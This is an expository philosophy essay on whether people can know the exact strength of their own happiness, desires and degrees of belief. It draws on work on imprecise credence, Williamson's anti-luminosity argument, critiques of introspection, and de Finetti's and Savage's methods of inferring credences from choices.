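# How precisely an agent can know the strength of its own happiness, motivation and beliefs

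## What it would mean to know the strength of one's own mental states

Feelings, wants and beliefs come in degrees. A person can be mildly or intensely happy, want a drink a little or badly, and think rain likely or almost certain. Introspection is the process of judging one's own current mental states without having to observe one's own behaviour. Many philosophers have thought the resulting knowledge unusually secure. Even if they are right, it may be imprecise. Someone may know perfectly well that she is happy, or fairly sure of something, but be able to say only roughly how happy or how sure she is.

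The philosopher Anna Mahtani illustrates the difficulty with two cases in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*. If someone is about to toss a coin you know is fair, and asks how confident you are that it will land heads, you say 0.5 and aren't tempted to say 0.501 instead. If they ask how confident you are that your neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard, probably no number comes to mind. If pushed, you might say 0.352, but you could just as well have said 0.353.

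A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Orthodox Bayesians, who model belief with probability, take a rational person's credence in anything she considers to be one exact number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On that model, you have an exact credence about the sardines as well as the coin. Mahtani gives two reasons for doubt. First, nobody knows the number, not even you, and it seems odd to be in a particular state of mind without knowing which, though she grants that some theories of knowledge make this less odd. Second, it is hard to see what about you could make the number 0.352 rather than 0.353. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed making you name a rate at which you would bet, which does produce a figure. You would say 0.5 for the coin every time, but you would pick the figure for the sardines on a whim, and with the same evidence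 you would have picked another on a slightly different afternoon.

### Why the number will not come

The sardines case could have several explanations. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, sets them out by asking why someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% doesn't say 79% or 85% instead.

Perhaps you have an exact credence and cannot make it out. Introspection then works like a cheap instrument, and the best you can do is estimate. Or perhaps the trouble lies in putting the thing into words: you discern your own confidence well enough but have no practice in attaching numbers to it, and round off. Haste can do the same. Lyon asks how confident you are, given five seconds, that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will yield 425 heads. You may know the formula and still come out with "less than 1%". (The probability of exactly 425 is about three in ten million, so the answer is true and very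 loose.)

Or perhaps you have no exact credence to find or express. Lyon illustrates this by contrasting a cloud with a marble. A better balance gives a more precise reading of the marble's mass, but some imprecision would remain for the cloud however good the equipment, because nothing settles where the cloud stops. Lyon points out that these explanations are compatible. Some credences may be exact but hidden, others may be inexact, and a person may also have only a poor sense of an inexact one.

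The contrast between the hidden marble and the cloud goes back to Isaac Levi, a philosopher who thought his Bayesian colleagues kept confusing the two. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, starts from mathematics that both camps use. A probability function assigns a number to each of a range of propositions. A theorist can describe a person's beliefs with a set of these functions, so that the person's credence in sardines runs, say, from 0.3 to 0.4. Levi asks what the set means.

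On what Levi calls the "black box" reading, the person has a single exact credence, and each function in the set is a hypothesis about what it is. The set measures somebody's ignorance of that credence, possibly the person's own. Levi calls this *imprecise* probability, and an orthodox Bayesian can accept it, since nobody expects measurement to be more exact in psychology than in physics. On the other reading, which Levi calls *indeterminate* probability, the person has no single exact credence and may properly use any function in the set to work out what to do. The orthodox Bayesian cannot accept this. Levi holds that even a superhuman reasoner ought sometimes to have no exact credence, because the evidence does not warrant one, so indeterminacy need not come from human frailty. On his view, a refusal to give a number can come from a "very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does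 not warrant one.

Levi uses an urn puzzle, due to Daniel Ellsberg, to show that the two readings differ in more than wording. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You choose between $100 if the ball drawn is red and $100 if it is black. Separately, you choose between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people take red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. If they have exact credences and choose the higher expected payoff, the first choice requires them to think red more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse, since yellow pays under both options. No single credence function fits both choices, even one hidden from the person. But if many functions are permissible, each option has the higher expected payoff on some of them, so a person can make both of these common choices without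 contradicting herself.

The choices do not prove that Levi's reading is true of the people who make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some theorists attribute the pattern to a suspicion that whoever offers a bet can rig the odds, which people with exact credences could also have. The puzzle does show that "she cannot tell what her exact credence is" and "she has no exact credence" are different hypotheses with different consequences.

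Since Levi wrote, "imprecise credence" has become the general term for a belief state that a theorist models with a set of probability functions, whatever the reason for using a set. "Indeterminate" keeps the stronger sense that there is no fact about which exact value the state has. The same encyclopedia entry also distinguishes a belief from its elicitation (getting someone to reveal it through questions or bets) and from the person's introspective access to it. A vague answer can come from any of the three.

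### Happiness, motivation and belief

People grade how happy they feel and how much they want something, as well as their credence in a claim. What is true of one kind of degree may not be true of the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three features that nearly every philosopher requires of an introspective process: it produces judgements about mental matters, only about one's own mind, and only about what is happening now or happened a moment ago. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be direct, take effort, or detect a state that already exists. On some views, the act of judging helps make the state what it is. The usual targets are conscious experiences, such as sensations and the felt side of emotion, and attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. According to the entry, these two classes may overlap, and introspection may not use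 the same mechanism for all of these targets.

Felt happiness belongs most naturally with the experiences. If someone asks how much you are enjoying a meal, the enjoyment is there for you to attend to. But "happiness" has more than one definition. In *Happiness Surveys*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1996) follows the old utilitarian one, a surplus of agreeable feelings over disagreeable ones. He contrasts this with the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven's definition, the degree to which someone judges the quality of her life as a whole favourably. A small child can be happy in Ng's sense but not in Veenhoven's. An adult who rates her life at 7 out of 10 may be summing up decades, which takes memory and standards of comparison as well as any feeling she has at that moment.

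Motivation is harder to classify. A craving can be felt as vividly as a toothache, but most wants persist when the person isn't attending to them. A sleeping student still wants her degree, and how much she wants it is largely a matter of what she would give up for it. Economists and decision theorists represent this kind of strength by utility, a number inferred from an agent's choices that represents how strongly the agent favours an outcome. Utility in this sense doesn't measure pleasure, since a parent may choose an outcome that will feel worse to her because it is better for her child. Ng attributes part of the long dispute over whether happiness can be measured to economists' use of "utility" for both satisfaction and the order of a person's preferences.

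Credence, too, looks more like a standing condition than an episode. You presumably have a credence about your neighbour's sardines without ever having felt anything in particular about them. Mahtani compares such a credence to a resting heart rate. Someone running on a treadmill has a resting heart rate, but she cannot find it by taking her pulse as she runs, because it is a disposition, the rate at which her heart would beat if she were at rest. If credences and desires are dispositions, then knowing their strength means knowing what one would do or judge in circumstances that may not obtain, and it is not obvious that one can learn this by introspection, however careful. Being sure may have a feel of its own, but the strength of that feeling is distinct from the strength of the disposition, and someone would have to show that the two go together.

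A self-report is any statement or rating that someone gives of her own state. It may draw on introspection or on something else. The entry on introspection gives the example of a person who concludes that she likes Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it. Her report may well be true, but it shows little about how finely she can discern her liking by introspection.

### What "twice as happy" would require

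When people attach numbers to their mental states, the numbers may carry more or less information than they seem to. In the 1930s the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured, and after seven years its members still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, identified confusion about the word "measurement" and proposed classifying scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

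The numbers on an **ordinal scale** show only order. For example, if three minerals are numbered 1, 2 and 3 by hardness, one could renumber them 1, 2 and 50 without losing any information. Questionnaire answers that run from "strongly agree" downwards are also ordinal. Larroulet Philippi (2021) observes in *On Measurement Scales* that we do not know whether the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" equals the distance from "agree" to "neutral".

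On an **interval scale**, differences between values are also meaningful. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios change in the conversion because the zero on each scale is a convention. Twenty is twice ten, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so "twice as warm" has no physical meaning on these scales.

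A **ratio scale** has a zero that means none of the quantity, and we can choose only the size of the unit. Length and duration are examples. Two hours is twice as long as one hour, and the ratio is the same when we measure them as 120 and 60 minutes.

"I am happier than I was" therefore requires only that levels of happiness can be ranked. "The move cheered me up more than the pay rise did" compares two differences. "I am twice as happy" also requires a zero point, where there is no happiness, positive or negative. In a passage that Ng quotes, Veenhoven denied that happiness has either equal intervals or an absolute zero. He wrote that he could say he was happier than as a teenager, but not that he was now twice as happy.

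Ng thinks this confuses whether happiness has ratios with how precisely he can know them. He cannot say that his happiness in 1995 was exactly 3.4506 times his happiness in 1967, but he is certain that it was between two and six times as great. He also cannot say that he drank exactly 1.2143 times as much water this morning as yesterday, yet volumes of water have ratios as well as an order. He proposes setting zero at the point where someone feels neither happy nor unhappy, or where the pleasant and the unpleasant balance. He cannot tell whether he was happier in 1986 or in 1987, so if vagueness were a reason to reject ratios, it would also be a reason to reject ranking. Simon Knutsson, writing on whether happiness and suffering are measurable, also holds that a quantity can belong on a ratio scale even if every measurement of it is approximate.

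The separation itself is sound. Whether happiness really belongs on a ratio scale is less clear, since Ng's main evidence is his own certainty about such comparisons, and a sceptic about introspection will want to know what that certainty is worth. (Comparing 1995 with 1967 is in any case a feat of memory, not of introspection in the strict sense.)

Similar questions come up for utility and credence. Levi treats two assignments of utility as equivalent when they differ only in unit and zero point, which puts utility on an interval scale, like Celsius. Probabilities have a fixed zero, so if credences were exact, it would make sense to call one event "twice as likely" as another. But the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whom Lyon quotes, says only that rain seems to him more likely than not. He doubts that anyone can even answer whether it seems to him more than π times as likely as not.

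### Unknown, underdetermined and indeterminate

A number can fail to be available in three ways, which are easy to run together.

A value is *unknown* to someone when it exists but she doesn't know it. Your marble may weigh 5.2 grams without your knowing it, even though a friend who weighed it yesterday does. A description is *underdetermined* when the available evidence does not single it out. If the only balance you have shows whole grams, its reading fits 5.2 and 5.3 grams equally well, no matter who reads it. A state is *indeterminate* when there is no fact about which exact value it has, as with Lyon's cloud.

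Two different numbers can describe the same fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* remarks that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit depends on agreement among people, not on facts about nature. More evidence would not help someone decide whether it is "really" 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Two numerical accounts of a person's desires may also differ only in their choice of scale. But if one account puts a person's credence in a claim at 0.352 and another puts it at 0.353, an orthodox Bayesian thinks that at most one of them can be right.

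Establishing one of the three does not establish another, though they are easy to confuse. Your credence may be exactly 0.352 even if you cannot tell it from 0.353. Underdetermination does not show that introspection is weak, because a record of someone's purchases may fit several accounts of what she wants while she knows quite well which is correct. Indeterminacy need not involve any failure of self-knowledge either. If your confidence about the sardines has no exact value, you may be describing it perfectly when you say "somewhere around a third, and I can't do better".

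One can also hold that several probability functions fit the evidence about a person without saying whether one of them is the true one. Levi mentions this position in a footnote and sets it aside because it makes no difference to the decision problems that concern him. It does matter for self-knowledge, because someone who puts a number on the strength of their own belief can get that number wrong only if there is a correct one.

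A quantity with no exact value can still have limits. Mahtani, who proposes that the word "credence" is vague, returns to the example of the runner on the treadmill. The runner could be at rest lying down in a cool room or sitting up in a warm one, among other ways, and her heart would beat a little differently in each, so no exact figure is her resting rate. The rate is still certainly above 20 beats a minute and below 200, and her doctor can use her rough estimate.

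## Arguments about how finely introspection can discriminate

Even if a feeling has an exact strength at every moment, the person who has it might be unable to tell how strong it is, or even whether she has it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued for this in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever someone is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. He holds that hardly any conditions are luminous, apart from trivial ones such as existing, though many philosophers have thought that being in pain and feeling cold are.

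### The cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that if she is in a position to know it, she does know it. The warming is so gradual that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out Williamson's argument as four claims about the series of instants, a millisecond apart, between dawn and noon:

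1. If she feels cold at an instant, she knows at that instant that she feels cold. (This is luminosity.)
2. If she knows at an instant that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next instant. (This is the margin for error.)
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

These four claims cannot all be true. She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows that she does, and by the margin for error she still feels cold a millisecond later. The same reasoning applies to each following millisecond, so she still feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth claim. The last two claims only describe the morning, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

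Some critics have dismissed the argument because it resembles the old puzzle in which one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. But Williamson doesn't assume that anyone who feels cold at one instant feels cold at the next. He can accept that there is a last instant at which the woman feels cold, because the margin for error implies only that she doesn't *know* at that instant that she feels cold.

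Williamson's reason is that knowledge has to be safe from error, meaning that you don't know something if you could easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, but is actually seeing a film of rain on a screen that a prankster has put outside. This person would have believed it was raining even if the rain had just stopped, and so doesn't know that it is raining. Williamson thinks the woman is in a similar position at her last cold instant, because she could easily have still believed she was cold a moment later, when she no longer was.

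### The arithmetic of a margin for error

Luminosity concerns yes-or-no conditions, such as feeling cold, but the argument also has consequences for degrees. Suppose that feelings have strengths from 0 to 100, and that a person cannot tell two feelings apart if they differ by 3 points or less (an arbitrary figure). She can know that her feeling is at least 50 only if it is at least 50 in every case she cannot tell from her own. Its true strength must then be at least 53, because at 52, for example, she couldn't rule out 49.

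To know that she knows, she needs a further margin. She must know in every case within 3 points of her own, and she knows only if the strength is at least 53, so her own must be at least 56. In general, if the threshold is *t* and the margin is *m*, then *k* layers of knowledge need a true strength of at least *t* + *km*. Nobody could have seventeen layers of knowledge that her feeling is at least 50, because that would need a strength of 101.

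The same reasoning limits how precisely she can know the strength. If it is exactly 60, the narrowest range she can know it to be in is 57 to 63, and the narrowest range she can know that she knows it to be in is 54 to 66. She can't know that it is exactly 60. In Lyon's comparison, her feeling is like a marble on a cheap balance rather than a cloud, because it has an exact strength that she can't measure exactly.

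But Williamson's argument doesn't establish how large the margin is. A six-hour morning contains 21.6 million milliseconds. If the woman's feeling crosses the whole scale in that time, it moves by less than five millionths of a point each millisecond, and a margin of that size is enough to produce the contradiction. Someone who could place her feelings to within a thousandth of a point would be extremely good at introspection, and her feelings still wouldn't be luminous. So if Williamson is right, introspection can't be perfectly precise, but it could be anywhere from extremely precise to very imprecise.

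### Whether feelings and judgements can come apart

Safety rules out false beliefs in similar cases, but it allows what you believe to be false in similar cases where you don't believe it. Berker (2008) bases his objection in *Luminosity Regained* on this point. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the very instant she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, and her last true belief that she feels cold may be safe.

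That would be a remarkable coincidence if the feeling and the belief were separate. But Berker points out that, for defenders of luminosity, what someone feels and what she believes about it after careful reflection are constitutively connected, which limits how the two can differ. Williamson's argument works only if there is no such connection, and Berker thinks that assuming this begs the question.

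Srinivasan defends Williamson in two stages. She first supposes that there is no constitutive connection. Even if the woman's belief ends exactly on time, she could easily have kept believing for another moment while having the same sensations. The possibility of that false belief makes her true one unsafe, just as an actual false belief would. Srinivasan treats this as an empirical claim about humans, whose dispositions to form beliefs do not perfectly match what they feel.

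For opponents who insist on the constitutive connection, Srinivasan defends another version of the argument, based on confidence. The woman's confidence that she feels cold declines gradually. If she knows at one instant that she feels cold, she is reasonably confident of it, and a millisecond later she is almost as confident. If she has stopped feeling cold by then, she has nearly the same confidence in something false, and Williamson concludes that her earlier confidence was not reliable enough for knowledge. Srinivasan thinks this version works whether or not the connection exists. Berker disagrees, because a defender of luminosity can hold that feelings constrain degrees of confidence too.

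The dispute is partly about how closely people's judgements follow their feelings. The connection Berker draws between the two is much less plausible for the strength of a feeling. Being in agony may involve being disposed to judge that one is in agony. But hardly anyone judges that their pain is of degree 53 and not 54, so it is hard to believe that being in pain to degree 53 involves a disposition to make that judgement. So even if Berker is right about feeling cold, people may know the precise strength of their feelings no better than Williamson supposes.

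For part of the morning, it may also be neither true nor false that the woman feels cold, so there may be no exact instant at which the cold ends. Jonathan Vogel, whose objection Srinivasan discusses, compares her with a baseball umpire who gets every clear pitch right but sometimes calls "ball" on one that is too close to call even on a replay. Vogel thinks the umpire still knows about the clear pitches, in which case the woman could know that she feels cold right up to the start of the borderline period. Srinivasan thinks a nearby belief that isn't true is enough to rule out knowledge, even if that belief isn't strictly false. Suppose an urn holds some perfectly red chips and some borderline ones, and you believe the next chip drawn will be red. Even if it turns out to be perfectly red, you didn't know it would be red, and Vogel agrees.

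Some critics reject Williamson's argument but still accept a limit. The paper *Anti-luminosity* rejects the argument as he gives it, but also denies that people always know whether they feel cold. It adds an example of someone who knows something without being in a position to know that she knows it. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the margin for error may count against the luminosity of knowledge, but that one can't straightforwardly extend the argument to belief.

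### Gross errors

Williamson's woman has trouble only near the point where she stops feeling cold. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) claims that most people make large and lasting mistakes about their current experience, even when they are calm and have plenty of time to reflect. He thinks you can be wrong about your visual experience of a pair of socks as you look at them, which is different from not knowing why you picked them.

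He begins with emotion, asking whether joy always feels the same or is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut, and whether there is more to experiencing an emotion than experiencing one's own bodily arousal. Most people he has asked find such questions difficult, though they could easily answer equally basic questions about cars. His wife once remarked that he seemed angry about having to do the dishes again, and her reading of his face was more accurate than his introspection. He reflected and sincerely found no anger, but he was wrong, as he says he usually is when this happens.

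His case from vision is more detailed. The eye picks out shape and colour precisely only in the central one or two degrees of the visual field, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Daniel Dennett demonstrates this with a playing card. If you fix your eyes on a point ahead, hold the card at arm's length out of view, and move it slowly inwards, it has to come almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen. Yet most people think that they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them.

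Schwitzgebel grants that this tests what people can see, not what their experience is like. But when people practise attending to the edge of their visual field without looking at it, most decide they were wrong about their experience too. He suspects they had thought everything was clear because they checked each object by looking straight at it.

The last case is conscious thought. In 2002 a seminar of professional philosophers of mind spent a week on whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond mental images and feelings. At the end, seventeen said it does and eight said it doesn't. Unless the two groups have very different minds, one of them is mistaken about something that goes on in them all day, and Schwitzgebel's argument holds whichever group it is. He also considers whether people's experience is much the same until they introspect, and introspection then changes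 it in different ways. Their reports might then be accurate, but they would know little about their experience the rest of the time.

A show of hands and a series of conversations reveal that sincere and practised introspectors disagree about basic matters, but they can't establish how often people are wrong. Ramm (2016) suggests in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment* that some of the supposed errors may not be errors. The eyes normally move several times a second, so people who said that a wide area is clear may have been right if they were describing vision as it is with their eyes moving. Ramm attributes the real errors to limits of attention, working memory and concepts, which also affect perception. For example, viewers attending to a basketball game can miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. If inattention is the cause, better methods should help, as they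 seem to with the edge of the visual field.

Ramm also reports a reply by the philosophers Tim Bayne and Maja Spener, who defend introspection within a restricted domain. They say it seems perverse to doubt someone's judgement that she is hungry, that she has an intense toothache, or that orange looks more like yellow than like blue. Schwitzgebel accepts that people can't easily be badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright colour in the centre of vision, but he objects to generalising from these cases, which he thinks unfairly favours introspection.

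Declan Smithies replies differently in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*. He concedes for the sake of argument that people are often wrong about their experience, and distinguishes two ways of being wrong. Someone who believes there is a dog because of a convincing hallucination makes a *brute error*, a false belief that her evidence justifies. Someone who ignores or mishandles her evidence makes a *basing error*. Smithies claims that introspection is open only to basing errors, because the experience itself justifies you in believing that you have it. You can fail to use that justification, but you can't have it when the belief is false.

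This privilege doesn't make introspection precise. In a note, Smithies considers someone whose visual experience represents a hen as an exact shade, red-48. She has justification to believe that the hen is red-48, but may be unable to form a justified belief that it is, because her dispositions aren't sensitive enough to distinguish red-48 from red-47 or red-49. By the same reasoning, a person whose happiness is exactly 53 has justification to believe that it is, but may be unable to form a justified belief to that effect. Reliabilists, who hold that justification depends on how reliably a person forms her beliefs, would say that she doesn't have this justification.

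### Errors about kind and errors about strength

Most of Schwitzgebel's examples concern what kind of experience someone has, or how it is structured. A person can be wrong about these things and still be right about how strong the experience is. A student waiting for exam results may be unsure whether she feels dread or excitement, yet quite sure that the feeling is intense. Someone can also be sure that she is happy but unsure how happy she is.

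A single mistake can be about both the kind of sensation you have and how bad it is. Smithies describes an initiation ritual in which someone threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches your neck with an ice cube. You mistake a mildly unpleasant sensation of cold for an intensely painful sensation of heat.

A few of Schwitzgebel's examples bear on strength. The width of the region we see clearly is a quantity, and someone who estimates it at thirty degrees when it is two is off by a factor of fifteen. Schwitzgebel may have missed his anger over the dishes because it was mild. He also asks whether you are happier weeding or going to a restaurant with your family, and suspects that most people have little idea what brings them pleasure, but he doesn't test this.

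He explains people's overconfidence by saying that nobody shows us when we are wrong about our own experience, so we never learn to be careful. This applies especially well to judgements of strength. A cook who guesses an oven's temperature can check a thermometer and do better next time, but no one gets a reading of her own contentment. The judgements that Bayne and Spener think secure include one about strength, but it is coarse. It may be perverse to doubt that a toothache is intense, but not to doubt that its intensity is 83 out of 100.

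### Working out a degree from evidence about oneself

How precisely a person can know the strength of her own mental state depends on how she learns of it. The philosopher David Lewis thought that people work out one another's beliefs and desires from behaviour and circumstances, using a theory of the mind that they know but have never stated. This view is called the theory-theory. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, describes it as the traditional view among Bayesians, who have held that people know their own credences the same way they know other people's. On this view, you know that you think rain is likely because you have seen the sky and picked up an umbrella.

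If so, you can know a credence only as precisely as you can infer it from what you have done and would do, and a flatmate with the same information about you could infer it just as precisely. You can infer your credence about your neighbour's sardines, for example, with hardly any precision.

Peter Carruthers, whom Dogramaci quotes, also thinks that people interpret themselves with the faculty they use on others, but he thinks they have more evidence about themselves. In his view, that faculty receives only sensory input, which includes mental images, feelings and inner speech as well as the sight of one's own behaviour. It has no direct access to attitudes such as beliefs. If you silently say to yourself "it'll probably rain", you have evidence that your flatmate lacks, but you still have to interpret it. Carruthers warns that various motives influence what people say, even to themselves,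 so inner speech doesn't directly reveal what they think.

On this view, precision should vary with the kind of state. The faculty can receive felt happiness, so a person might judge its strength fairly precisely. She can learn the strength of a belief or a want only through words, images and feelings, so she can judge it no more precisely than these allow. Her errors may also be systematic. For example, if she would like to be a confident person, her inner speech may express more confidence than she has.

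### Special access to credences

Dogramaci thinks that people do have a special access to their own credences that nobody else has. He agrees with the mathematician Frank Ramsey, though, that this access is not a feeling of conviction that grows with the strength of the belief. Ramsey rejected that idea in 1926 because people often have no feeling at all about the things they believe most firmly, such as what they take for granted. Dogramaci therefore looks for another kind of access.

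Dogramaci considers several theories of introspection that philosophers developed for all-or-nothing belief. On one theory, the brain contains a scanner that detects the brain's own states, so precision would depend on how good the human scanner is. On another, having a credence partly consists in being disposed to introspect it. This resembles the connection that Berker defends for feeling cold, and if it held for every exact degree, self-knowledge could be as precise as the credences themselves. Dogramaci finds neither theory incoherent, but is unsure how plausible they would be once someone had worked them out for ratios between credences.

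He prefers to start from language. According to credal expressivism, a view that Seth Yalcin and Eric Swanson developed, someone who says "Ed is probably late" is expressing a high credence that Ed is late, not describing her own mind, much as someone who says "birds fly" expresses a belief about birds. So if she finds herself saying "Ed is probably late", even silently, or believing it, she has evidence of how confident she is. She can learn her confidence this way only to the precision of "probably", "almost certainly" and "fifty-fifty".

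Dogramaci then raises a difficulty for his own view. Perhaps introspection tells people only which of two things they are more confident of. That would put their credences in order, but probabilities also have to add up. Your credence that a die will land on an even number should equal the sum of your credences in 2, 4 and 6, and it is not obvious how anyone could introspect a sum. Considering how you would bet doesn't solve the problem. Even if you knew all your preferences and utilities perfectly, Dogramaci argues, they would entail only an order among your credences. With only an order, Bayesians couldn't compare one person's confidence with another's, or explain a hard choice by saying that two credences are very close together.

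He answers that ordinary talk of likelihood already contains some arithmetic. People say that one thing is twice as likely as another, or that the odds are five to one. If you say that rolling a 2 is a third as likely as rolling an even number, and say the same of a 4 and a 6, you plausibly express three credences that add up to a fourth. He admits that this works only for neat cases. It doesn't explain how you could know that your credence that either the home side or the visitors will win is the sum of your credences in each side winning.

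Dice are also a rather favourable example. Anyone who can count the faces of a die can state these ratios, so her stating them is weak evidence that she has detected them in herself. People speak much less precisely when they have nothing to count. They may say that rain was two or three times likelier than snow, and about the sardines only "maybe". On Dogramaci's view, we should therefore expect exact answers about dice and coins and rough ones about most other things. But, as Lyon noted, someone who gives a rough answer may only be rounding off an exact credence.

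### Looking at the evidence instead of inward

Gareth Evans noticed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider world affairs, not your own mind. Philosophers call this feature of belief *transparency*. In *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, Tang asks whether it extends to degrees of belief, so that you could find out how confident you are that it will rain by asking how likely rain is. If it did, your self-knowledge would be as precise as your judgement of the odds. For example, you would know that your degree of belief that a fair die will land on 6 is one in six, because you know that is the chance.

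Tang argues that the transparency method fails. To begin with, the method requires the question about likelihood to be about the world. If "rain is 80% likely" merely expresses the speaker's confidence, as credal expressivists think, then she isn't looking outward when she says it. Dogramaci suggests combining transparency with expressivism, so his proposal doesn't count as transparency by Tang's standard, although it may still be a way of finding out one's credence.

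Suppose instead that likelihood means objective chance. Ida knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. She knows that her credence in heads is 0.5. But when she asks what the chance of heads is, she can only answer "either 0 or 1". She could average the two, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is, but those weights would be her own credences again.

Tang's most promising alternative is to ask how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Ida's evidence supports heads to degree 0.5, so the coin is no longer a problem, but other cases are. You may be 70% confident of something a reliable friend once told you, but have forgotten how you came to believe it. You can still say how confident you are, even though you can no longer consult the evidence.

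Another example is Callum, a trainee doctor who can't tell whether the evidence shows a tumour to be benign. A senior colleague he trusts tells him how likely it is, but because of a loud noise he can't make out whether the colleague said "very likely" or "very unlikely". He now knows that the evidence points strongly one way or the other. He also knows that his own confidence that the tumour is benign is still about a half.

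People may still learn some of their credences by looking outward, such as their credences about dice. But Ida and Callum know how confident they are in some other way, which may be less precise. Tang allows that someone who is 99.85% confident of a claim might know only that she is roughly 99% confident.

### A noisy signal

In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, the philosopher Jorge Morales models introspection the way psychologists model the detection of a faint light or tone. A mental state produces a noisy internal signal, and the person judges the state from that signal. Judgements about stronger experiences tend to be more reliable. Morales can therefore accept both that it is perverse to doubt an intense toothache and that Schwitzgebel failed to notice his own irritation.

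Random error limits precision differently from a fixed margin of 3 points. Suppose that each time someone attends to a feeling, she perceives its true strength plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. She will then rank two feelings correctly about 76% of the time if they are 3 points apart, 59% if they are 1 point apart and 99% if they are 10 points apart. Even when the difference is tiny, she will do slightly better than chance. If she could attend to each feeling nine times and average the results, she would correctly rank feelings 1 point apart about 76% of the time, provided that the errors were independent and the feelings didn't change. But feelings often do change, and averaging would not remove an error that pushed every reading in the same direction.

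Detecting a feeling is also a different task from grading its strength. A severe toothache is easier to notice than a twinge, but two severe toothaches may not be easier to rank than two twinges. That depends on whether the noise in introspection grows with the strength of the feeling, which only experiments could show.

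## Why choices do not settle an agent's beliefs and desires

Every choice depends on both beliefs and desires, so a single choice doesn't show how strong either is. A woman may take an umbrella because she is fairly sure it will rain, or because she thinks rain unlikely but hates getting wet. If introspection is noisy, choices might be a better guide, since someone who can't say how likely she thinks rain is will still either take an umbrella or leave it at home. De Finetti, the statistician Leonard Savage and many economists after them hoped to infer a person's exact credences and utilities from enough such choices.

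### Reading a credence off a bet

De Finetti's method uses a unit bet, which pays £1 if some proposition is true and nothing if it is false. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person whose credence in rain is 0.8 and who can buy a unit bet on rain for 70p. She has a 0.8 chance of gaining 30p and a 0.2 chance of losing 70p, so on average she gains 10p. At 80p she would break even on average. De Finetti inferred the credence from the price. If 80p is the most she will pay for the bet and the least she will accept for selling one, her credence in rain is 0.8.

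This arithmetic treats pence as utility. That may be reasonable for small sums, but it also requires an extra pound to be worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Suppose she sells ice cream and earns almost nothing in the rain, so an extra pound is worth twice as much to her on wet days. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. If she pays *x* pounds for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, she gains 1 − *x* when it rains, which counts double, and loses *x* when it doesn't. She breaks even when 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so she will pay up to 67p. De Finetti would put her credence in rain at 0.67, but it is 0.5, and she pays the extra because the bet is a kind of insurance.

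The economist Robert Aumann described such a case in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He would still rather win $100 if she survives than if a coin lands heads, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Anyone who inferred his credences from his bets would overestimate how likely he thinks she is to survive.

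### What Savage proved

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage did not use money. In his framework, a *state* is a way the world might turn out, a *consequence* is something that might happen to the agent, and an *act* determines which consequence she gets in each state. He assumed only that she has preferences among acts and that these obey certain axioms. For example, she must be able to rank any two acts, and her ranking must be transitive. If two acts have the same consequences whenever it rains, only their consequences in dry weather may affect her preference between them. Replacing a worse consequence with a better one must never make an act worse. Suppose she would rather win a prize when it rains than when the home team wins. She must then have the same preference whatever the prize is.

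Preferences of this kind can be used to measure credence numerically. Suppose she would rather win a prize if it rains than if a fair coin lands heads, but would prefer winning it if at least one of two tosses lands heads. Her credence in rain is then between 0.5 and 0.75. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, so Savage could find her credence to within about a thousandth by checking whether she would rather bet on rain or on larger and smaller groups of those sequences.

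The precision comes from the axiom that the agent can rank any two acts. Mahtani's example suggests that someone may choose on a whim between a prize she wins if her neighbour has sardines in the cupboard and a prize she wins if any of 361 of the 1,024 sequences comes up. Theorists who drop the axiom usually get a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

Savage's result is a representation theorem. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, says such theorems give conditions under which numbers can mirror the structure of something that isn't numerical. For instance, comparing the lengths of two rods corresponds to comparing two numbers, and laying the rods end to end corresponds to adding them. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey his axioms, she can be represented as always preferring the act with the higher expected utility, and only one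 probability function allows this. Her utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

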